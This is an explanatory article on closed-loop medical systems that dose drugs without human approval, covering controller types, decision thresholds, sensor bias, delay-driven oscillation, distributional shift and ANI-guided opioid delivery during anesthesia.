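# Closed-loop machine-learning systems that act without human intervention: automated drug delivery and other embedded decisions

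## What a closed loop is and what removing the human step changes

A closed-loop medical system measures a patient, chooses an action, carries it out and measures again, without a person approving each action. For example, a hospital might use a model that reads the heart rate, blood pressure and movements of patients who cannot speak and predicts whether they are in pain. If the prediction triggers a nurse's pager, the nurse checks the patient and decides whether to give a painkiller. If it triggers a pump instead, the pump starts an opioid infusion without that check. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but a false alarm that would have sent a nurse to the bedside now gives an opioid to a patient who doesn't need it.

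The pager version is an advisory system, which recommends an action that a person must carry out or approve. The pump version is a closed loop. Opioids are a hard case for a closed loop because too much stops the patient's breathing and too little leaves them in pain. A system that receives only a pain signal can also hold that signal exactly on target while the patient's breathing fails.

Closed loops in medicine are older than most of the software now associated with them. In the 1950s, Bickford and others automated the delivery of an anesthetic vapor using the patient's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021, *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices*). Bedside machines of the 1960s and 1970s measured glucose and infused insulin or dextrose in response. According to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026),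 in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, these machines proved that the idea worked but were much too bulky for use outside a hospital. Their wearable successors, which dose insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, are now the most widely used closed loops that deliver a drug. Nearly all loops in clinical use run control rules that engineers designed, while dosing rules that a computer learned from data have mostly been tested on past records or on small groups of volunteers and patients.

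### The parts of the loop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls these machines physiologic closed-loop controlled devices. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines one as a device that automatically adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor that takes measurements from the patient. Anesthesia machines, ventilators that adjust oxygen, pumps that raise blood pressure, insulin systems and temperature-control systems can qualify.

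Such a device has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures something about the body. The controller compares the measurement with a target value or target range and computes a dose, which the actuator, usually a pump, delivers. The sensor then measures the drug's effect and sends the new reading to the controller. This feedback closes the loop. A household thermostat works the same way, with a heater as the actuator.

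Feedback lets a controller correct errors that nobody predicted. If a dose is too weak for a patient, the next reading shows it and the controller gives more. This works only if the reading reflects the quantity the designers want to control, and often the sensor cannot measure that quantity directly. FDA gives the example of oxygen for newborns. The quantity to control is the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood-gas measurement may be impossible, so the device uses a pulse oximeter on the skin. The device can control arterial saturation only as accurately as the oximeter estimates it.

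Pain is harder to measure than blood oxygen. A patient under anesthesia cannot report it, so a loop that doses painkillers has to rely on a proxy such as a nociception index, which estimates the body's response to painful stimuli from signals such as heart-rate variability. Machine learning can produce this estimate, even when the controller that uses it is a plain formula. It can also predict future values, or replace the controller and choose the dose. The term "AI-driven pump" could describe any of these systems, which fail in different ways.

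*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a 2020 review, reserves the term physiological closed-loop control for regulating a variable of the patient. A ventilator that keeps its own gas mixture at the oxygen fraction a doctor has set falls outside this definition because its feedback loop controls the machine. A target-controlled infusion pump, which anesthesiologists in many countries use routinely, isn't a closed loop on the patient either, because it doesn't measure the drug's effect. It aims at a drug concentration in the blood or at the site of action, but computes that concentration from a population model of how bodies handle the drug. A patient who responds unusually therefore gets the same infusion as any other patient with the same settings.

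### From advice to unsupervised action

Some systems fall between paging a clinician and controlling the pump directly. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which engineers still cite, has ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design can offer a lot of both. For dosing, four levels are enough to show what changes as the human step is removed.

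With advice, the software displays a pain score and the nurse decides what to do. With action on approval, the software proposes a dose and the pump waits for the nurse to accept it. With a chance to veto, the software announces the dose and the pump delivers it after a short wait unless someone cancels. With unsupervised action, the pump delivers the dose and the nurse may find out afterwards.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, as revised in May 2026, classifies software in nearly the same way. Software is assistive or augmentative if it supplies data or a score without drawing its own conclusion. Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, a clinician implements or rejects the software's recommendation. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens.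 At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician steps in. Even at Level III, the AMA expects a physician to review how the treatment is going, typically over several interventions, so the course of treatment may be supervised even when individual doses are not.

The large change comes when a system that needed a nurse's approval to give a drug instead gives it unless the nurse vetoes it. Suppose the nurse is busy with another patient for ten minutes. If approval is required, nothing happens, and the patient may be left in pain. With only a veto, the system gives the drug. Because it now acts when nobody responds, it is a closed loop, whatever its screen looks like.

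One device can also have different degrees of automation for different decisions, and FDA ties the level of automation to the particular decision. Insulin systems, for example, adjust background insulin without anyone's approval, but most still depend on the user to enter the carbohydrates in a meal. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review, similarly recommends reporting the autonomy of hospital robots along several dimensions, including who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, because a single label hides those differences.

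### What the person in the middle supplied, and what it cost

A nurse who is paged by an alarm checks whether it is plausible. In an operating room, electric cautery, muscle relaxants and movement can all distort the EEG signal that an automated anesthesia system uses to estimate how deeply a patient is unconscious, and FDA lists them among the things a designer must examine. An anesthesiologist who sees the reading jump when the surgeon switches on the cautery can discount it, but a controller will act on it unless someone anticipated the problem and programmed a check.

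People also tend to err on the side of the less harmful mistake. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison in which dermatologists and a learned classifier both struggled to tell benign from malignant moles. The dermatologists over-diagnosed cancer, which was safer but lowered their apparent accuracy. The classifier had no such bias toward the safer error, a problem Challen and colleagues call "insensitivity to impact". Their evidence comes from diagnosis, but the problem also applies to a dosing model trained only to be right on average, because its training counts an overdose and an equally large underdose the same.

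Removing the human step also removes information that the sensors never receive. Ordinary care often rests on a full assessment of the patient, while the device uses one measured variable, and FDA asks manufacturers to spell out that difference. *Robotic Anesthesia* (2014) reports a complaint of this kind about the Sedasys machine, which gave the sedative propofol during procedures run by gastroenterologists. The complaint was that a machine could not adjust sedation to the discomfort expected at particular points of the procedure. A person in the room knows that the painful part is coming in a minute, but a feedback system can respond only once it has begun. Meals pose the same problem for insulin delivery. The sensor would detect their effect too late, so the user still has to announce them, which is the only human step left.

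A person also takes time to act, and errors can be noticed in that time. Shneiderman notes that with medical advice there may be time to reflect on a recommendation, consult a colleague or look into it further, whereas a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator must act before anyone could intervene. Removing the delay can also undermine evidence from earlier testing. FDA describes a dosing table that clinicians tested by adjusting an infusion once an hour. A manufacturer then builds the table into a controller that updates far more often. Nobody has tested the table at that speed, and the controller may change the dose again before the body has fully responded to the last change.

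The human step also makes someone responsible for the dose. In anesthesia that person remains, at least formally. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (2026) states that an anaesthetist must supervise the algorithms, but it also lists as a benefit of closed loops that one anaesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. The requirement and the benefit are in tension, because the anaesthetist in the control room remains responsible for every patient while knowing less about each of them.

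Still, the human step can be unreliable. Wingert and colleagues point to bias, distraction, fatigue, and differences in practice between anesthesiologists. Manual adjustment is also slow. An insulin system that changes its delivery every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, too many for a patient or nurse to approve one at a time. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023), a randomized trial, compared anesthesiologists with an automated system for dosing a sedative, a muscle relaxant, and remifentanil (a very short-acting opioid given by continuous infusion during surgery). Patients were adequately controlled 87% of the time under the automated system and 65% under manual dosing, and the results varied more between patients under manual dosing.

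Challen and colleagues write that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when their shift is nearly over. To be fair, a pump that runs without a nurse should therefore be compared with one supervised by a nurse who is attentive only some of the time.

### Three kinds of controller

The simplest controllers follow rules that someone wrote down. A rule may be a single threshold (if this reading goes above that value, give fluid) or a decision table taken from clinical guidelines. Fuzzy logic belongs here too: it encodes a clinician's reasoning as graded rules, so that "slightly high and rising fast" can count for something. The commonest written rule is a formula, proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. It takes the error, which is the gap between the reading and the target, and computes

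dose rate = a × (error now) + b × (sum of past errors) + c × (speed at which the error is changing)

where engineers choose the constants a, b and c. Anyone can recompute a PID dose by hand and see why the pump did what it did. The drawback, as Al-Dhaleai and colleagues explain, is that PID reacts: glucose has to move before the formula responds, and insulin under the skin takes 10 to 15 minutes to begin working and peaks after one to two hours.

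To compensate for that delay, model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to simulate different sequences of doses and picks the one whose predicted result stays closest to target. It gives only the first dose, then computes a new sequence when the next reading arrives, so that fresh data can correct errors in the forecast. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomized crossover study in which a personalized version kept glucose in range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID. Five hours after an unannounced 65-gram meal, glucose was 181 mg/dL under model predictive control and 220 under PID, with no significant difference in time spent too low. The advantage depends on the model continuing to match the patient, whose insulin sensitivity and habits can change.

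A learned policy is a rule, often a neural network, that a computer has fitted to data and that maps what is known about a patient to a dose. Reinforcement learning is the method most often proposed for fitting one. The designers define a score, called the reward, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. Experimenting with doses on sick people is hard to defend, so much of the work uses offline reinforcement learning, which fits the policy to past records only. Nobody writes the rule by hand, and there may be no short explanation of why the policy gives a particular dose.

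In late 2026, the controllers in routine use, especially for insulin, are written rules and model predictive control. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) lists the algorithms in the commercial systems: model predictive control in CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ, PID in the MiniMed 780G, and fuzzy logic in MD-Logic. Most current designs use model predictive control or combine a predictive model with rule-based safety limits. Some also adapt to their user over time, which slightly blurs the line between engineered and learned controllers. But tuning an engineered controller to one person is a much smaller step than learning the whole dosing rule from data.

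Closed-loop anesthesia is less settled. *Modeling drug retention as memory effects in obese patients* (2025) reports that clinical trials remain limited and most systems use PID control, although its account of recent studies favors model predictive control.

Learned policies are experimental in both fields. For insulin, Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report a pilot randomized crossover trial of a neural-network controller. It kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for an established model predictive controller, with about the same time below range. This is a respectable result for a controller that needed a sixth of the computation, but it doesn't yet suggest better glucose control. For anesthesia, *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* (2024) mentions a study by Moore and colleagues in which reinforcement learning controlled propofol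 in healthy volunteers more accurately and stably than a conventional technique. Healthy volunteers are an easier test than surgical patients, who bleed, take other drugs and respond to incisions.

In 2019 Challen and colleagues thought autonomous systems were a long way from practical use in medicine. They could imagine AI algorithms that keep learning in use one day controlling insulin pumps and ventilators directly. Closed-loop systems have since spread much faster than the use of learning in them. *Closed-loop therapy* (2025) counted six clinically approved insulin systems, all of which still required the user to announce meals. Doctors' billing codes show a wider spread of AI. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports one AI-classified code in 2021 and 43 accepted under the taxonomy since, including insulin dosing, though that count includes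 software that only advises. Insulin pumps controlled directly by a learned policy have only reached pilot trials. The FDA's 2023 guidance contains no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the agency asks manufacturers who want to build such a controller to discuss it with them.

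## How a prediction error becomes a dosing error

A prediction model usually outputs a probability. The hospital model described earlier might estimate a 60% chance that a patient is in pain. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a needless opioid dose is far more harmful than a needless page to a nurse.

### When a probability justifies a dose

Let p be the predicted probability that the patient needs treatment. Let c_FP be the cost of treating someone who doesn't need it (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of failing to treat someone who does (a false negative). Treating is a mistake only if the patient doesn't need it, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of not treating is p × c_FN. Treating is the better choice when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to

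p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The costs can be in any unit, including the severity of an illness, because only their ratio matters.

Suppose, for illustration, that missing a patient in pain has a harm score of 10, a false page 1, and a needless opioid dose 50. The alert should then fire when the predicted probability of pain is above 1/11, or 9%, and the pump should deliver a dose only when it is above 50/60, or 83%. At a predicted probability of 60%, the system should page the nurse and leave the pump off.

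A model can be accurate enough to trigger an alert but not to start a pump. Imagine 100 patients, 20 of them in pain, and a model that flags 18 of those 20 along with 8 of the 80 who are comfortable. Only 69% of the flagged patients are in pain, which is enough to justify a page but not a dose. With the same invented penalties, ignoring everyone's pain would give a total of 20 × 10 = 200. Using the model for alerts reduces the total to 28, with 8 false pages at 1 each and 2 missed patients at 10 each. If its flags start a pump instead, the 8 needless doses add 400 to the 20 for missed patients. The total is then 420, and the patients would be better off without the system.

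Doctors reason this way without the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Pauker and Kassirer formalized the idea for medicine, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts, and machine-learning researchers later built their own literature on it. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same formula, with B and H replacing c_FN and c_FP.

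An opioid slows breathing even in a patient who is in pain, so c_FN should be a net cost, the difference between how that patient fares without the drug and with it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how easily such costs can be set wrongly. A published table of costs for bank loans charged 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same in both cases, so the entries had been measured from different baselines. A designer who ignores the harm done by a correct opioid dose makes a similar mistake and sets the threshold too low.

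The harm from an error also differs between patients, so *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) computes a separate threshold for each case. If a needless dose is assigned a harm of 190 (again an invented number) in a patient with weak breathing, that patient's threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

Controllers that act on forecasts need a different calculation. A pump, for example, may give a drug now to prevent an event forecast for the next half hour. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula counts outcomes twice when the treatment is meant to prevent the event that defines the disease, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one. For these cases they derive a threshold on the untreated risk of the event, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events it prevents. If a drug prevents half of the events and harms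 2% of patients, the threshold is 4% for a patient who minds the harm and the event equally, and 8% for one who minds the harm twice as much.

Every version needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of patients with a prediction of 0.9 really do need treatment. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that fixed thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident. Elkan writes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases in the right order but usually gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

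A model can be too overconfident to control a pump but still be useful for alerts. Suppose that only 60% of the patients with a prediction of 0.9 are in pain. Paging a nurse for them is still right, because 0.6 is far above the paging threshold of 0.09. But dosing them has an expected harm of 0.4 × 50 = 20, compared with 0.6 × 10 = 6 for withholding the drug. A hospital could use this model for alerts without noticing anything wrong, then harm patients by connecting it to a pump.

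### Small error rates, repeated all day

A controller that updates every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so errors that are rare per decision can be likely over a week. Suppose each decision has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and one error doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of a day without an error is then 0.999^288, or about 75%, so the chance of at least one error is about 25% in a day and 87% in a week.

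These figures are illustrative, and the assumption of independent errors is wrong for real sensors. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, stress that a glucose sensor produces a time series rather than separate measurements. Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, compared 79 ten-day recordings from one commercial sensor, the Dexcom G6, with laboratory blood measurements. They split the error into calibration error, random noise, and the lag between glucose in the blood and in the fluid under the skin. Their median coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the random noise in one reading and in the next, five minutes later, which falls to about 0.3 after half an hour. The calibration error lasts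 much longer, changing slowly over the ten days.

Errors also cluster at particular times. Tauschmann, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Sensor Life and Overnight Closed Loop*, note that glucose sensors are least accurate on the first day after insertion. Lying on a sensor can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes, mostly at night, according to Blauw and colleagues.

Clustered errors are more dangerous than isolated ones, even though they leave more days free of errors. If the average stays at 0.1% of decisions but the errors come in unbroken runs of three hours, or 36 decisions, a run starts only about once in four months, and nearly every day is free of errors. If each wrong decision adds 0.1 units of insulin and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, an isolated error lowers glucose by 5 mg/dL, which the controller can make up for at the next readings. A full run adds 3.6 units, enough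 to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL if nothing makes the controller cut back.

Average accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. Blauw and colleagues consider an average difference of around 12% between sensor and blood readings acceptable for closed-loop control, but regard occasional large errors as a problem. They also warn that a bad reading may go unnoticed, because users of the sensors they reviewed might check with a fingerstick only every 12 to 48 hours. A system that makes a decision every five minutes would make 144 to 576 dosing decisions between checks. Newer factory-calibrated sensors such as the G6 don't need fingersticks for calibration, which is easier for the user but removes a routine check.

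*Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* reports one such error in a hospital trial of an engineered insulin loop. One of the 18 participants had a sensor that read between 75 and 175 mg/dL below the fingerstick value at two consecutive scheduled checks, which would be very unlikely if errors were independent. The trial went well overall, with participants spending well under 1% of the time at low glucose.

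### What feedback corrects and what it cannot

Feedback corrects errors that show up in the readings, even when nobody has identified the cause. Suppose a person's glucose would sit at 210 mg/dL without extra insulin, each unit lowers it by 50, and the target is 110. The person needs two units. If a worn pump delivers only 80% of each dose, glucose stays above 110, and the controller raises the dose until it commands 2.5 units and the person receives 2.

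An error in the sensor itself is different, because the controller has nothing to compare the reading with. If the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, the controller stops adjusting when the reading reaches 110, and the true glucose is then 70, on the edge of hypoglycemia (dangerously low glucose). In general, a controller that removes all measured error drives the body to

true value = target − sensor bias

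where the bias is the reading minus the true value. PID control works like this because its sum of past errors keeps changing the dose for as long as any measured error remains. Better tuning doesn't help; it only brings the patient to the wrong value sooner. Meanwhile the display shows a steady 110.

The bias of 40 mg/dL in the example is illustrative and large. Blauw and colleagues class errors of 40% or more as "large" inaccuracies, which includes a reading of 110 at a true glucose of 70. By comparison, *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases* cites a study of adults with a rare metabolic disease, conducted without a closed loop, in which sensors read 15.3 mg/dL too high on average and 19.5 mg/dL too high during hypoglycemia. A constant bias of 15 mg/dL would settle the patient in the example at 95, which is harmless. The danger comes from a sensor that is much worse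 than average and stays that way. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* names poor calibration and rapid drift in a sensor's sensitivity as causes of persistent deviations that lead to too much insulin. A sensor that reads too low causes the opposite error and leaves glucose too high.

Oxygen control has the same weakness. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports that many studies have found that pulse oximeters read too high in patients of color, and that the error grows as oxygen falls. If an oximeter reads three points too high, a controller with a target of 94% would settle the patient at 91%. If the error does grow as oxygen falls, the reading is least reliable when the patient most needs oxygen. But the bias varies between devices. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults*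 pooled over 10,000 data points from nine studies of a single oximeter and found only one significant difference between dark and light skin, of 0.28 percentage points at saturations between 70% and 80%.

Bias is harder to detect in a pain monitor than in a glucose sensor, because a fingerstick can show that a glucose sensor is wrong, but an unconscious patient cannot say that the nociception index is too high.

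### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Even an accurate sensor leads to bad doses if the controller doesn't allow for delay. Let x(t) be the distance between the signal and its target at step t, and suppose that at each step the controller removes a fraction k of the deviation from d steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

The delay d can represent an old measurement or a drug that acts late. In this illustrative example, something pushes the signal 100 units off target at step 0. With no delay and k = 0.8, each step removes 80% of the deviation, so 100 becomes 20 and then 4. The table shows the same controller with delays of one and two steps.

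| Step | Deviation with a delay of one step | Deviation with a delay of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | −76 | −60 |
| 5 | −28 | −140 |
| 6 | 33 | −156 |
| 7 | 55 | −108 |
| 8 | 29 | 4 |
| 9 | −15 | 129 |
| 10 | −38 | 215 |

With a delay of one step, the deviation stands at 100 twice before the first correction takes effect. Each of those values triggers a correction of 80, so the signal overshoots to −60, but the later swings get smaller. With a delay of two steps, the deviation stands at 100 three times and triggers 240 units of correction, although each correction of 80 is reasonable for the value that triggered it. The swings then grow, and the next one goes beyond −300.

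The deviation dies out only if k, the fraction corrected per step, is greater than 0 and less than 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)), where d is the delay in steps. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) states this exact condition, which goes back to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976). The upper limit on k is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one step and 0.618 with a delay of two. Correcting 80% per step is therefore stable in the first column of the table, where the limit is 1, and unstable in the second, where it is 0.618.

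More frequent updates make the limit stricter. If a drug takes effect all at once after an hour, a controller that updates hourly has a delay of one step and can correct up to 100% per update, while one that updates every five minutes has a delay of twelve steps and can correct up to about 13%. A dosing table that works at hourly intervals can therefore fail inside a faster controller, as in the FDA example in the previous section.

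The same problem arises with real drugs, which act gradually. Insulin delivered under the skin acts so slowly that the system makes many decisions, one every five minutes, before a dose has had most of its effect. The sensor adds much less delay. Vettoretti and colleagues estimated a median lag of just under four minutes for the G6.

Accumulation is a related danger. Suppose the body clears half of a drug every four hours and a pump gives the same dose every hour. After a day the body holds about six doses' worth, and four hours after the pump stops it still holds about three. A controller that uses only the latest reading, without accounting for the drug already in the body, will keep adding more while earlier doses are still taking effect. The equation above also understates the danger because it allows corrections in both directions, whereas a pump can stop giving insulin or an opioid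 but cannot remove what it has already given.

Delay also means that a short sensor error can have a long effect. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a 2026 case report, describes a child using an insulin loop whose sensor sometimes gave falsely low readings, mainly when the sensor was under pressure. The system reduced or stopped the insulin, and high glucose often followed after the readings recovered, possibly because of the missed insulin. Several episodes required manual intervention. A single case can't show how common this pattern is, but the sequence is what one would expect given the delay.

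### Patients unlike the training data, and readings that don't arrive

Distributional shift is a difference between a model's training data and the patients it is used on. Sometimes the only difference is how common a condition is. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of patients with and without the condition, because learning algorithms tend to do best on balanced data. Challen and colleagues warn that the model will over-diagnose the rarer case unless the developers correct for this afterwards.

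Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose that half of the patients in a model's training data were in pain, and the model gives a new patient a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 10% of patients on the new ward are in pain, the starting odds there are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 1/9 gives even odds, so the correct probability is 0.5. With the invented costs from earlier, the system would start the pump at 0.9 but only page a nurse at 0.5. Elkan proves the general rule, which holds only if pain shows up in the patient data the same way in both places. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) makes the equivalent correction by moving the decision threshold instead of the probability.

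Such shifts also happen gradually. Challen and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney injury that produced more and more false positives as the condition became less common. A system for reading eye scans worked on images from one make of scanner but not from another until its developers added a step to standardize the images. But a sepsis detector trained in intensive care also worked in a community hospital, so a change of setting does not always make a model less accurate. All of this evidence comes from models that predict or diagnose, not from closed loops.

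Engineered controllers have the same problem, because their designers choose the constants and the patient model with particular patients in mind. FDA points out that drug response varies between patients and within one patient, as disease progresses, other drugs are added or the time of day changes. Trials may not cover that range. *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)* compared automated with manual oxygen control for two hours each, and included no children with skin darker than type 4 on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Studies of oximeters give the most reason to doubt the sensor's readings in those children.

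A loop can also create its own distributional shift. Hospital records mostly show patients whom clinicians kept within reasonable limits. If a learned policy makes a small error, the patient moves toward values that are rarer in those records. The policy had less data to learn from there, so its next dose is less reliable. A wrong recommendation from an advisory system has this effect only if someone follows it.

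Missing data cause a similar problem. Challen and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a low risk of disease when relevant information is missing, without telling the clinician that the prediction is unreliable. They propose that the system give no prediction in such cases. That works for advice, but a pump with no prediction still affects the patient, even if it only continues at the last rate or stops. If the signal drops out at a glucose of 180 and the software holds that value, the controller keeps correcting a high that may already be over. Blauw and colleagues recommend switching to a fallback treatment when readings have been missing for more than 10 to 20 minutes, by which time the controller has made two to four decisions without fresh data.

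### Learning from data the loop has changed

A loop's own doses shape the records used to judge it. If the glucose sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high and the loop holds the reading at 110 all day, the log shows perfect control while the true glucose is 70. Only a measurement from outside the loop, such as a fingerstick, can reveal the error.

Needless doses can go unnoticed in the records in the same way. Suppose a pump gives an opioid to 100 patients whom a model predicts will soon be in pain. Only 70 of them would have been in pain without the drug, and it prevents pain in all 70, so none of the 100 ends up in pain. All 100 doses look right to someone who counts comfortable patients as successes, while anyone checking whether the predicted pain appeared would conclude that every prediction was a false alarm. In fact 70 doses were needed and 30 were not, but the records cannot show this because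 nobody observed what would have happened without the drug.

Closed-loop control also makes it harder to learn what the drug does. A successful controller varies the dose to keep the measured signal nearly constant, so its records show little relation between the two. Similarly, a good thermostat holds a room at the same temperature while fuel use rises and falls with the weather, and someone who looked only at fuel use and room temperature might conclude that the heater does nothing. A new controller trained on such records could badly underestimate the drug's effect.

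Repeated retraining can make an error grow. In a thought experiment, Challen and colleagues describe a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative treatment. Their deaths confirm the prediction, and retraining on the new data strengthens it. The same reasoning applies to dosing. If each new version of a policy gives one group of patients 10% less painkiller than its training records show, and the next version is trained on those lower doses, the group gets 59% of the original dose after five rounds.

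Retraining too rarely is also risky. When a safety alert changes how doctors should use a drug, someone can edit a written rule the same day, but a learned policy has only records of the old practice to learn from. Challen and colleagues warn that it may keep recommending a drug that regulators have withdrawn, and in a closed loop the pump would keep giving it.

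## Automated opioid delivery during surgery and after it

Pain is a conscious experience, so a patient under general anesthesia doesn't feel it. But an incision still causes nociception, the nervous system's response to tissue damage, which raises the heart rate and blood pressure. Anesthesiologists give opioids during surgery to dampen this response, and they have usually judged the dose from those two signs, though neither is specific to nociception. *Pain Assessment Using the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) in Patients Undergoing General Anesthesia*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, notes that many patients with high blood pressure during surgery already have enough painkiller. A controller that gave more opioid for every rise in blood pressure would overdose these patients, so designers of opioid loops have looked for a better signal.

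### From heartbeats to a nociception index

The Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) comes from the University Hospital of Lille in France, and the company MDoloris sells the monitor. The monitor needs only an electrocardiogram. A healthy heart speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows with each breath out, mostly because of the parasympathetic nerves, which slow the heart at rest. Nociception suppresses these nerves, so the variation shrinks.

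The monitor records the time between successive heartbeats over a 64-second window. It filters out the slow changes and converts the size of the fast ones, which reflect parasympathetic activity, to an ANI score from 0 to 100. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration based on Analgesia Nociception Index monitoring*, explain that parasympathetic activity predominates when the score is above 50 and has withdrawn when it is below 50. Single scores are noisy, so the monitor displays an "instant" ANI averaged over 120 seconds and a "mean" ANI averaged over 240 seconds.

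Averaging smooths the signal but delays it. Suppose a patient's true level drops immediately from 70 to 30 when the surgeon cuts. If each score changes in proportion to how much of its window falls after the cut, the instant ANI passes 50 after about a minute and a half and the mean ANI after about two and a half minutes, so a loop that used only the mean would always respond late to an incision.

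Researchers test such an index by giving anesthetized patients a painful stimulus and comparing the readings before and after it. *The Analgesia Nociception Index's Performance During Remimazolam-Based General Anesthesia* used a ten-second electrical stimulus and found that the ANI detected painful stimulation under remimazolam. A controller also needs a target value, and this kind of test doesn't show which value is best for a patient.

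The calculation also assumes that the parasympathetic nerves control the timing of the heartbeat. A pacemaker may set the timing instead. In an irregular rhythm such as atrial fibrillation, most of the variation comes from the heart itself. Dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate the heart and other organs, also disrupts this control. Hureau and colleagues excluded patients with any of these conditions, along with diabetics with damaged blood vessels. A hospital that adopted the loop would need another way of dosing these patients.

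Drugs can also interfere with the ANI. Atropine, for example, speeds up the heart by blocking the parasympathetic signal. In *Analgesia Nociception Index-Guided Remifentanil versus Standard Care during Propofol Anesthesia*, Sabourdin, Burey and colleagues (2022) stopped following the ANI in any patient who received atropine or ephedrine, which raises blood pressure. The published rules of the Lille loop do not account for either drug, although six of the 26 patients on automatic control received ephedrine.

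Other monitors use other signals, such as pupil size and the pulse wave in a finger. The Nociception Level index combines the finger pulse wave, skin conductance, heart rate and heart-rate variability. Its developers used machine learning to find the formula that turns these measurements into a score, according to *Reduced postoperative pain using Nociception Level-guided fentanyl dosing during sevoflurane anaesthesia* (Meijer, Honing and colleagues, 2020). A closed-loop system that used this index would therefore depend on machine learning for its input, even if an engineer had written every dosing rule.

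### Does following an index help patients?

Most of the evidence on nociception indices comes from advisory systems, in which a clinician reads the index and sets the dose. *Nociception monitors vs. standard practice for titration of opioid administration in general anesthesia* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 randomized trials with 1,957 patients. Clinicians who followed a monitor gave on average 0.71 standard deviations less opioid during surgery. Results varied widely between trials, and 92% of the variation was beyond what chance would explain. Pupil measurement and the Nociception Level index produced clear reductions. The reduction with the ANI was 0.23 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.57 to an increase of 0.11, so the pooled trials don't establish that it reduces opioid use.

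Patients in the monitored groups had their breathing tubes removed slightly sooner and had less nausea. Their pain after surgery and the amount of opioid they needed for it were no different.

Sabourdin and colleagues did find that using the ANI reduced remifentanil use. They randomized 80 women having gynecological surgery, and in one group the anesthesiologist adjusted remifentanil every five minutes according to the index. These women received a median of 4.4 µg/kg/h, compared with 5.8 under usual care. Both groups used about the same amount of morphine over the next 24 hours.

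The reduction in opioid use depends partly on how much the comparison group gets. In the same team's earlier trial of a pupil monitor in similar patients, the usual-care group received 7.9 µg/kg/h. Sabourdin and colleagues suggest that practice at their center had changed since then. If the ANI group's 4.4 µg/kg/h were compared with the older figure, the reduction would look nearly twice as large even though the ANI monitor was no better.

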